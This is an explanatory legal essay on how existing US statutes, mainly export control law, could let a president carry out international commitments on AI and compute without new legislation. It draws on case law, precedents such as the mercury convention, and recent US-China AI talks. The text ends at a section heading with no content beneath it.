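# Existing US statutes as a legal basis for international commitments on AI and compute

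## How a president can commit the United States without a new law

An international commitment is a promise one government makes to another. The president makes nearly all US commitments, and most never reach the Senate as treaties. Governments have begun to discuss commitments on artificial intelligence (AI), which could include limits on compute, meaning the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI, and the amount of calculation those machines perform. A president who joined such an agreement would need legal power at home to carry it out. Without a new law, that power would have to come from statutes Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports or mobilizing industry for defense.

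### The promise and the power to keep it

International law determines whether a president's promise binds the United States to another country, but the executive branch also needs power under American law to carry out the promise. Lawyers call this power implementing authority, and a president can make a valid promise without it.

The United States can have an international obligation that its own courts do not have to enforce, as the case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the convictions of Medellín and some fifty other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court accepted that the country had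 an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum was law that Texas courts had to follow. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

If a president promised another government that no American company would train an AI model above a certain size, the promise might bind the United States, but it would not bind the companies unless an American law let the government order them to comply. Government lawyers therefore check whether existing law covers each part of a promise before the United States signs it.

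A president needs domestic legal authority to carry out even an informal promise. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created no duty under international law, but President Obama could suspend sanctions under it only because the sanctions statutes let a president waive them.

### The forms a commitment can take

The Constitution spells out one procedure for making international agreements. Article II lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 vote.

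An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote the Constitution requires for treaties. Most of the binding international agreements the United States has made are executive agreements, according to *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service. International law counts executive agreements as treaties, so other countries have little reason to care about the difference. Within the United States, a good deal depends on where the president got the authority to make the agreement.

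Both houses of Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary majority, before or after the president negotiates it. Lawyers call this a congressional-executive agreement. All 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States entered into between 1985 and 2020 took this form. One lawsuit argued that NAFTA, the trade pact with Canada and Mexico, was void because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit as a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to decide. The form is well established, but using it for an AI agreement would usually require the new law that the president hoped to avoid.

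A president can base an executive agreement on a statute or treaty already in force. For the agreements it reported to Congress through October 2025, the State Department cited statutes more than any other authority and earlier treaties least, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Some of those statutes expressly let the president conclude agreements, and others do not. For an agreement with Canada on flood risk in the Columbia River Basin, the Department relied on an existing treaty and a law that appropriated money for the project. By that standard, a president's lawyers could cite an export control statute for an agreement on chips without much difficulty. But the practice is limited evidence that such a statute authorizes an agreement, because the Department generally does not explain how it reads statutes that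 don't expressly do so, and a citation in a report to Congress is not a court ruling.

The weakest basis for a binding agreement is the president's own constitutional power, with no statute or treaty behind it. The Congressional Research Service doubts that such a "sole executive agreement" can govern foreign trade, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. There is little case law. In 1953 a federal appeals court invalidated an executive agreement that aimed to keep foreign potatoes off the American market, reasoning that the power over foreign commerce belonged to Congress. But the executive had also failed to follow an investigation procedure that a statute required, so the court arguably did not need to decide the constitutional question. A president who promised to restrict chip exports on constitutional power alone would invite the same objection,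 because chip exports are also foreign commerce.

A nonbinding instrument is a political commitment that creates no duty under international law. Presidents use these instruments freely, and the closest thing to a judicial test of them came in 1974. The executive branch had persuaded foreign steelmakers to promise limits on their shipments to the United States, and a consumer group sued. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, the appeals court in Washington upheld the arrangement, largely because the promises were not presented as enforceable. The dissenting judge argued that the two sides had bargained and expected each other to comply, and that the executive was bypassing a comprehensive scheme Congress had already enacted for restraining imports. That argument would have some force against an informal deal on chip exports, which Congress also regulates in detail, but hardly any against a promise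 to exchange information.

The 2026 essay *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers* argues that nonbinding agreements face no real constitutional constraints and only undemanding statutory ones. The main statutory constraint is a duty to tell Congress. Since 2022 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the secretary of state to send Congress, every month, the texts of new international agreements and of certain nonbinding instruments. According to the Congressional Research Service, a nonbinding instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used a written request to seek the text of arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people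 the United States had removed, and the secretary later submitted it. The Act exempts nonbinding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

### Why a statute gives the president the strongest position

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure. Truman relied on the president's own powers, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorted presidential acts by how they relate to what Congress has done, than on the majority opinion.

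- Where Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. It includes everything the Constitution gives the president and everything Congress can delegate. Courts presume the act valid, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only the presidency's own powers to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the result may depend more on circumstances than on legal theory.
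- Where the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb." The president wins only if the Constitution gives the presidency a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure among the acts that defy Congress. The Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let the government take private property under certain conditions, but Truman had not met the conditions of either. Congress had also considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947.

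This scheme also applies when the president makes an international agreement. In 1981 the United States won the release of American hostages in Iran through an executive agreement that required it to transfer frozen Iranian assets and end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. The Supreme Court upheld both steps in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. It found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorized the asset transfer, so the president acted with the full authority that congressional approval gives. It found no statute that authorized suspending the lawsuits, and relied instead on a long history of presidents settling such claims and Congress accepting the practice. There is no comparable history for limits on AI training.

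An order to an AI company could therefore be legally secure or very unlikely to survive a court challenge, depending on the statute behind it. The statute's wording must also cover the specific action. President Trump lost the tariff case *Learning Resources* in 2026 because the Supreme Court held that the same emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs.

### Six obligations and five statutes

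An agreement on AI and compute might contain any of these obligations:

1. Control chip exports, so that advanced AI chips do not reach countries or buyers outside the agreement.
2. Count and locate chips, so that each government knows how many its companies hold and in which data centers.
3. Report large training runs, by requiring developers to notify the government when they train a model with more than a set amount of calculation.
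4. Cap training, by forbidding runs above a set amount.
5. Admit inspectors from other countries or an international body to data centers and laboratories.
6. Share incidents and test results, so that one government learns what another has found about dangerous failures or abilities of AI systems.

International commitments on AI and compute differ considerably in how much domestic legal authority they require. To share information that the government already has and may lawfully disclose, officials do not need to order anyone to do anything. A cap on compute, however, restricts a private company's use of its own machines inside the United States, and an inspection brings foreigners onto its premises. Both are much harder to carry out without a clear statute.

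Five bodies of existing law are the likeliest sources of implementing authority:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for national defense.
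- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.
- The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to make chips in the United States and attaches conditions to the money.
- The laws governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) let that agency write technical standards and, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models with developers' cooperation.

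Congress wrote none of them with a cap on AI training in mind.

### What the United States has promised so far

The United States and China have put two AI commitments in writing, a dialogue and a channel for incidents. (The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies, not a promise to another country.)

The US-China dialogue on AI dates from Trump's visit to China in May 2026. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that by September 24 the first session had just taken place, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

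President Xi was in the United States that week for a state visit. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but each government published a list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange in November 2026, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, which ChinaTechNews quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, except that it uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence," and schedules the next exchange "by" November.

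Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and neither mentions chips, training runs or inspections. Both read like nonbinding instruments. They address only one of the six obligations, the sharing of incidents and test results, and they cover only the incidents. The president hardly needs a statute for that, since American officials can already talk to Chinese officials.

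Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the claims went further than before without a matching change in the written record. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes the line that AI should always remain under human control, but attributes it to Xi alone. The agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention guardrails, military AI or any session of the Dialogue.

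The military claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a CNBC interview the next day, which AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, which leaves out many smaller decisions. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

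If the two presidents made a binding oral agreement, the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to put its substance in writing and send it to Congress. If they only reached a political understanding, and the Pentagon carries it out under its own authorities, Congress may never receive a text because of the exemption for defense instruments.

Meanwhile, the United States has kept using its existing powers over compute without China's agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers, AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

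## When existing law is enough to carry out an agreement

If Trump and Xi, or any later pair of leaders, agreed on a text with real obligations, State Department lawyers would have to work out whether the United States could meet them without a new law. They would follow Circular 175, an internal procedure dating from 1955 for negotiating and concluding agreements. No single statute sets out the whole test, but in substance it has four steps.

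1. List every duty separately, and state who has to do what. Nobody can match "limit dangerous compute" to a statute. "Refuse licenses for exports of this class of chip to these countries" is specific enough to check.
2. Find a statute that already permits the act. It has to cover both the act and the person the government wants to control. A power to license exports does not by itself let an official stop a training run in Texas.
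3. Check that no other statute forbids the act. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information unless a law authorizes them to. The government might lawfully collect the number of chips each company owns and still be unable to hand the list to a foreign government.
4. Choose the form. If every duty passes, the president may be able to make a binding executive agreement. If one fails, negotiators can drop it, delay it until Congress acts, or soften it into a promise to ask Congress for the power. They can also make the whole text nonbinding, though officials would still need legal authority to do what it describes.

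The fourth step is harder than it looks because a statute that lets an agency do something does not necessarily let the president promise another country that the agency will keep doing it.

### Power to perform and power to promise

Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Department refuse export licenses for chips. The department can refuse them this year and grant them next year. A binding agreement to keep refusing them would remove that choice under international law, and lawyers disagree about whether Congress also authorized such a commitment when it authorized the refusals.

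Some statutes expressly authorize the executive branch to make international agreements. In 1792, Congress authorized the postmaster general to arrange mail exchanges with foreign postmasters, and the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 contains many such authorizations for particular subjects. Other statutes grant much less authority. One arms control provision lets the secretary of state draw up plans for inspection systems but put them into effect only "as authorized by law." An official could cite it as authority to design data center inspections but would need another statute to conduct them.

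Most of the argument is about statutes that regulate a subject domestically and do not mention international agreements. *Executive Agreements Plus* (Bodansky and Spiro, 2016) proposes a new category for agreements that rest on such statutes, in the context of whether President Obama could join the Paris climate agreement without Congress. It argues that the usual division into treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements leaves out agreements that Congress has supported but not specifically authorized. The paper calls these "executive agreements plus" (often written "Executive Agreements+") and claims that they have a long, previously unnoticed history.

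The justification is that the agreement complements existing federal law, or is at least consistent with it. On this view, if Congress has regulated a problem domestically, the executive may deal with the part that crosses borders. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, held a version of this view. He thought it was enough for an agreement to fit "within the fabric of existing law," be fully consistent with it and need no further legislation. His position would help a president who wanted to make an AI agreement but had no AI statute to base it on.

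The main objection, made by Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, is that every act of the federal government needs authorization from the Constitution or Congress, and a statute can be consistent with an agreement without authorizing it. A defender could reply that Congress has accepted the practice over time. The Supreme Court used roughly that reasoning in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* to uphold the suspension of claims against Iran. But Bodansky and Spiro do not make that argument, and they concede that the practice is "not yet constitutionally entrenched." Hathaway and colleagues add that Congress can hardly accept a practice it doesn't know about.

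Another critic, Wirth (2021), is much closer to Bodansky and Spiro on the substance. In *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority*, Wirth agrees that the executive had made agreements on this basis before Paris, especially on air pollution. But Wirth objects that Bodansky and Spiro make categorical claims about the Obama administration's approach, which can be tested against earlier practice and case law, and that their tone inflames an already heated dispute. As the title suggests, one can treat these agreements as implicitly authorized by statute, without inventing a fourth category.

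The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law courts often consult, has drafted a similar position. According to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, the draft requires every executive agreement to have a source of authority in the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or more than one of these, though the authority can be implied. On its face, this means that it isn't enough for an agreement to be merely consistent with existing law. The draft went to the institute's members in 2026. Hathaway and Bradley are two of its three drafters, so it isn't an independent check on their view.

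In practice, the two sides may disagree less than their labels suggest. Where a statute directs an agency to work with other countries, most of these scholars could probably find some authority to make an agreement. They would disagree about a statute that only regulates American companies and has no international provisions.

### Mercury and counterfeit goods

The Minamata Convention on Mercury is the clearest precedent for joining a substantial agreement based on existing law. It controls mercury in products, industrial processes and emissions. The United States signed it and deposited its acceptance on November 6, 2013, without a Senate vote, and was the first country to complete the process. The State Department said the country "can implement Convention obligations under existing legislative and regulatory authority," as quoted by IISD (2013), an environmental policy institute.

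In *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Yang (2015) sees this as the main reason the United States could join, after decades of failing to join similar environmental agreements. National Law Review's *United States Ratifies Convention Restricting Use, Emissions, and Handling of Mercury* called the route "highly unusual." The department's explanation covers performance, the second step of the test, but does not identify a law that let the president make the promise.

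The United States also protected itself against later changes to the Minamata Convention. Under a declaration on the convention's *United States of America* page, an amendment to an annex binds the country only if it separately accepts that amendment. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement. Its technical thresholds, such as the amount of computation that triggers a report, would go out of date quickly, and an annex that updated automatically could create duties that no American statute covers. A separate acceptance step would let government lawyers check whether existing law is enough to carry out each change. The drawback is that the United States might spend long periods under older thresholds than the other parties.

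The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011, a deal among several governments on enforcing intellectual property rights, was much more controversial. The US Trade Representative first suggested that the president could conclude it on constitutional power alone. Senator Ron Wyden and some law professors objected. In a March 2012 letter to Wyden, Koh instead argued that existing intellectual property law already let the government do everything the agreement required, and that Congress had called on the executive in a 2008 statute to work with other countries to establish international standards for enforcing those rights.

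The first part repeats the mercury argument. In the second, Koh tried to show that Congress had wanted international action. This part is weaker, because officials can work with other countries on standards without binding the United States to them. In a piece published that May, Goldsmith called the agreement's constitutionality doubtful. The European Union rejected the agreement in July 2012 and it never took effect, so no court ruled on Koh's theory.

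The US legal argument for authority to make the commitment on mercury was no stronger, and arguably weaker, since the State Department's public explanation did not cite any request from Congress. The United States nevertheless became a party and was still reporting as one in 2025. How much opposition an AI agreement faces in Congress and industry may therefore matter as much as the quality of the legal theory.

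### What the executive cites in practice

When the State Department reports an agreement to Congress, it attaches a memo citing the legal basis. For decades these memos were not public, so nobody outside government could tell how often presidents relied on weak legal authority. Hathaway and colleagues sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 memos, covering unclassified agreements reported between January 1989 and January 2017. Their research team spent about two years reading the roughly 1,000 different authorities cited in the memos, and graded each authority by how clearly it lets the executive make an agreement. They gave each memo the grade of the clearest authority it cited.

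| Best authority cited | All memos (5,689) | Science, space and technology (551) | Nonproliferation (273) | Finance, trade and investment (636) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express power to conclude agreements | 44% | 13% | 20% | 37% |
| Power to negotiate | 7% | 30% | 1% | 23% |
| Power to give or receive aid, or to buy and sell | 12% | 3% | 16% | 11% |
| Power to cooperate with other countries | 12% | 34% | 55% | 1% |
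| Statute or other source with no arguable power | 17% | 17% | 4% | 25% |
| Constitution only | 7% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The executive therefore cited an express power to make agreements in fewer than half the memos. That share may be too high, because the team first asked only whether an authority allowed some international agreement. The team then checked a random sample of 93 memos with the top grade. In 76 percent of them, the authority behind the grade covered the particular agreement, and in most of the rest, another authority cited in the same memo did.

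The memos in the science column are probably the closest guide to an AI agreement, and only 13 percent of them cite an express power. The most-cited statute in the "negotiate" grade, which appears 239 times, gives the secretary of state primary responsibility for coordinating major science and technology agreements. A memo on AI testing or incident reports could plausibly cite it. The 2008 language that Koh used for the counterfeiting agreement seems to fall in the "cooperate" grade, the most common grade for both science and nonproliferation.

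These numbers describe what the executive does and are weak evidence of what the law allows, since hardly anyone challenges such agreements in court. The study also examines only the authority to make an agreement, so it doesn't show whether agreements whose memos had weak citations had strong domestic statutes for carrying them out. Some of the agreements with poor grades may therefore have been easy to carry out, as the mercury convention was. About three quarters of the memos in the "no arguable power" grade also cite Article II of the Constitution, and some of those agreements may be valid on the president's own authority.

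### What Congress gets to see

Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act in 2022 partly so that this reasoning would be disclosed. The original act of 1972 gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. The amendment replaced this deadline with monthly reports, which also cover agreements signed or finalized but not yet in force. The department must separately list the agreements and instruments that took effect, and must publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. Exemptions include classified material and certain military matters.

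With each text, the department must give Congress a "detailed description" of the legal authority for it, citing every authority the executive relied on, down to the section and subsection where possible, and explaining any reliance on Article II. Nixon (2026) notes in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the department must also identify any new or amended statutory or regulatory authority that the executive expects to need for full implementation. For an AI agreement, this could be the most useful part of the department's report, because if the president promised a cap on training that no statute supported, the department would have to tell Congress so in writing.

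So far the department has given Congress much less than that for nonbinding instruments. According to the Congressional Research Service, every legal statement the department published for them through July 2026 relied only on the president's Article II power to conduct diplomacy, in identical wording. One of those instruments was a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, so the exemption for instruments resting on defense authorities doesn't exclude every text about military AI from the reports.

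The act is harder to apply to an unwritten understanding if it is nonbinding, because the rule that oral agreements must be put in writing covers only binding ones. If Trump and Xi's understanding about humans in military decisions is nonbinding, the department could argue that it has nothing to send, even if the defense exemption does not apply.

The department is also often late in reporting agreements to Congress and publishing them. Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, on 311 unclassified agreements and nonbinding instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third reached Congress after the deadline, and one of them took almost five months. The department missed its publication deadline about half the time. Congress has twice cut off money for carrying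 out unreported agreements, in the late 1980s and from 2005 to 2007, but each time the money became available once Congress received the text, so the executive loses very little by being late.

### Trade deals without advance approval

Recent presidents have relied on this mixed authority most visibly in trade. The last law giving trade agreements a fast track through Congress expired in July 2021. Since then the United States has made a critical minerals agreement with Japan and a trade agreement with Taiwan, both in 2023, and announced deals with Britain and the European Union in 2025, all without advance approval from Congress. The Congressional Research Service calls such agreements "hybrid" because it is unclear how far they rest on the president's own powers and how far on powers Congress has delegated.

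Defenders of these agreements point to the general authority Congress gave the Trade Representative to negotiate and conclude agreements. The State Department has cited that authority for a deal with Israel on farm products and another with Saudi Arabia on vehicle safety standards. Defenders also note that agencies can often carry out such deals under their existing powers, and that Congress has arguably accepted the practice by letting it continue.

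The last of these is weak because Congress has spoken on the issue. In December 2022, members of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to President Biden that using sole executive agreements on broad trade matters interfered with Congress's authority. In August 2023, Congress passed a law approving the Taiwan agreement after the fact and setting conditions for later ones.

The argument from the Trade Representative's statute would only partly apply to AI. Chips are traded goods, so a president could plausibly present an agreement on chip exports as a trade agreement and cite the same authority for making it. An agreement to cap AI training inside the United States would be much harder to justify this way.

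In trade, too, a president can do a lot without a binding agreement. In 2022 the United States settled a dispute over Canadian solar products with a memorandum that committed it to suspend certain tariffs. Under its terms, the memorandum was not binding under international law, but Canada still got the tariff relief it wanted. A nonbinding chip agreement could work the same way, as long as the export statute lets officials take the steps set out in the agreement.

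### The bar on limiting American armaments

A military AI agreement, and perhaps a compute agreement too, must comply with a Cold War law. Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code prohibits any action under its chapter "or any other Act" that would oblige the country to cut or cap the "Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" to a "militarily significant" degree, except through a treaty with Senate consent or further legislation from Congress. The original 1961 version had no threshold of military significance. Congress added it in 1994, so limits below that threshold are no longer prohibited.

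The reasoning that worked for mercury does not work where the section applies. A president could not rely on an existing export control or emergency statute alone, because the section covers action under "any other Act" and requires *further* legislation. Whether it applies to AI depends mostly on the meaning of "armaments," and no court has decided whether that includes compute.

There is a respectable case that the section covers a limit on AI training. The definitions in *Chapter 35* of the U.S. Code describe arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds." AI systems already help armed forces find targets and steer drones, and software that does this is in practice part of the weapon. A cap on training would also limit what the Pentagon could later obtain from American companies. The section exists to stop a president from bargaining away military strength without Congress, and a tight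 enough cap on compute might reduce that strength more than scrapping some missiles would. The executive branch would find it awkward to deny that compute matters to military strength, because it has justified its controls on chip exports to China largely by the chips' military uses.

The first argument against this is that an armament, in ordinary English, is a weapon. A data center used mostly to answer customers' questions is not a weapon, even if the Pentagon rents part of it. Steel and oil matter to war too, but nobody would call a trade agreement on steel a limit on armaments. The phrase "of the United States" also fits the government's own arsenal better than the property of private companies.

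Section 2576, a nearby provision, seems to support this side. It requires agencies to give the secretary of state information about certain programs. It lists armaments in one item and "technology with potential military application" in another, which suggests that Congress distinguished between the two and left the technology out of section 2573. But the item on technology also mentions "weapons systems," which are surely armaments, so the two items overlap and the list doesn't prove much.

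The narrower reading seems better for civilian compute and the broader one for military systems. A binding promise not to field certain autonomous weapons would very likely need a treaty or a new law, as would a binding cap on the armed forces' own training runs if it were tight enough to matter. Chip counts, incident reports and export controls on chips would need neither, since none of them reduces or limits what the armed forces have. A general cap on training by American companies falls in between, and the argument that it limits armaments gets stronger as the cap gets lower and as the military depends more on commercial models.

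Section 2573 appears to have two gaps. It applies only to actions that would "obligate" the country, so it probably doesn't cover a nonbinding instrument. It also refers to action under a statute, which might leave room for an agreement based on the president's power as commander in chief. Presidents have used that power for ceasefires, prisoner exchanges and joint exercises, but using it to set a lasting limit on American weapons would go much further. A court could read section 2573 as evidence that Congress opposed the move, which would put the president in the weakest of Jackson's categories.

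Negotiators could avoid most of the difficulty by exempting military systems from a binding cap. The other side would then have to accept an agreement that left out the uses it probably fears most.

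## Export controls on chips under the Export Control Reform Act

American law covers a promise to control chip exports better than any other obligation that would bind private companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, those regulations have required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.

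### What Congress wrote

Two passages in ECRA's statement of policy, 50 U.S.C. § 4811, suit an international agreement well. One allows the government to restrict exports where necessary to significantly further its foreign policy or "to fulfill its declared international obligations." The other says that one purpose of export controls is to "carry out obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements."

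The looser words in that list, "commitments" and "arrangements," help a president who has made only a political promise. The passage also mentions multilateral export control regimes, groups of governments that agree on lists of goods to control. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not a treaty, so Congress evidently expected BIS to carry out nonbinding instruments too.

Other paragraphs encourage the executive to seek agreements by stating that the United States should take "all the necessary steps" to get other governments to adopt and enforce consistent controls, and should limit the controls it applies alone. Section 4812 makes part of this mandatory, since the president "shall" seek other governments' cooperation. When officials identify an emerging technology that needs control, the secretary of state must propose it to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not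 added it after three years, officials may decide whether to keep the unilateral American control.

The act gives the president broad power to control exports of items under American jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons." This power also covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within one foreign country). Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists sixteen specific powers. BIS can draw up control lists, require licenses and attach conditions to them, demand information, monitor shipments, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

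ECRA is the strongest of the five statutes for a promise about chip exports, with two reservations. Unlike IEEPA, it does not require the president to declare an emergency. After ECRA's predecessor lapsed, presidents kept the export rules in force for years under IEEPA.

ECRA directs the president to seek cooperation but does not expressly authorize concluding agreements. On the scale Hathaway and colleagues used for the State Department's memos, it would probably fall among the powers to negotiate or cooperate, which most scholars in that dispute could likely accept.

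The policy section also contains conflicting purposes. The government must give "full consideration" to the effect on the American economy, and controls must not harm American leadership in technology. The section's last paragraph allows the government to use ECRA only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. Read literally, this would require every chip rule to promote human rights, help NATO forces work together and strengthen industry at once, which few rules could do. A court would more likely ask whether a rule is consistent with the list as a whole. Even so, a chipmaker could use the section's language to fight a strict agreement with China.

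### How the controls reach a chip

BIS controls AI chips first by their performance. The EAR's control list sets thresholds for total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, based on the company's published figures.

BIS also controls exports based on who will use the item and for what purpose. Its Entity List names foreign companies and institutions, and a seller generally needs a license to send them even goods that anyone else could buy freely. Its end-use controls apply to particular purposes. For example, a November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips that the seller knows will go into an overseas data center supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

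None of this would achieve much if it applied only to goods leaving the United States, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS reaches those chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some foreign-made goods because of the technology behind them. Congress wrote out a version of the test in a 2024 law on exports to Iran. A foreign-made item meets it in one of two ways:

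- The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The item comes from a foreign plant that is itself the direct product of such technology, or that has a major component which is.

The seller must also know that the item is going to Iran, or into certain equipment made in or bound for Iran. Taiwan's chip factories rely on American design software and American machines, so a chip can meet a test like this even if no part of it has ever been in the United States. BIS can also claim jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if more than a minimal share of its content is American.

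A foreign manufacturer could object that ECRA mentions only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and that BIS stretched the phrase by regulation. The Iran law is a good but incomplete answer. It shows that Congress clearly knew of the method and approved of it, but it applies only to Iran and only for seven years. A challenger could also ask why the law was necessary if ECRA already gave BIS the power. The most likely reason is that Congress wanted to require the control for Iran rather than leave the choice to BIS.

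This rule may be BIS's most valuable tool for an agreement on compute, since it lets the United States make promises about chips it does not manufacture. The version for advanced chips applies to sales anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope in November while formally rescinding most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

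ECRA's power over what Americans do is much narrower. The president can control the activities of "United States persons," wherever they are, only in relation to a short list:

- nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons
- plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Congress added the word "security" to the statute's list in December 2022, but the list does not include AI training. BIS has still used its power creatively. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, reasoning that the chips could serve weapons programs. A president could probably stop American engineers from helping a foreign army train a model, but would need a more strained argument to stop them from helping a foreign online retailer.

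BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company within days. Section 4813 lets it do so by "specific notice", which exporters call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without a public rule. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to halt sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, weeks before it published any regulation. A president could start carrying out an international commitment the same way, but the other government might be unable to confirm it because the letters are not public.

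### A bargain carried out by suspending a rule

Companies on the Entity List could often buy through subsidiaries that were not on it. On September 30, 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. In October, China announced broad export controls on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year.

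BIS used ECRA to carry out the American half of the agreement, through a suspension that took effect on November 10, 2025, eleven days after the two presidents met. Congress did not vote on the suspension. BIS did not have to ask for public comment because ECRA exempts it from the usual procedure.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the one-year suspension by only two months, from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. The new date falls a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami, so BIS may have wanted to leave the matter open for that meeting, though it gave no reason.

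The notice does not mention China or any bargain. BIS cited the general grants of power in sections 4812 and 4813 as its authority, but not the policy language about carrying out international commitments. It did not need that language, since an agency that can impose a license requirement can usually suspend it. The language would also have fit poorly, because it supports controlling exports, and the promise to China was to control fewer of them.

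The suspension of the affiliates rule is the clearest case so far of ECRA being used to carry out a deal between the US and China. It went smoothly, but it was an easy case because BIS only had to pause a rule that had been in force for six weeks, and exporters had little reason to complain. A promise to deny chips to third countries would require new restrictions, which sellers would resist and which BIS would have to justify under ECRA's policy section. The suspension also gave China nothing lasting, since the rule will apply again in January unless BIS acts.

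Officials who negotiate with China now also help write the export rules. BIS (2026) announced that its November rule on overseas data centers was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ECRA assigns most export control powers to the commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy, but lets the president also rely on the heads of other agencies "as appropriate."

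### One H200, from Taiwan to China

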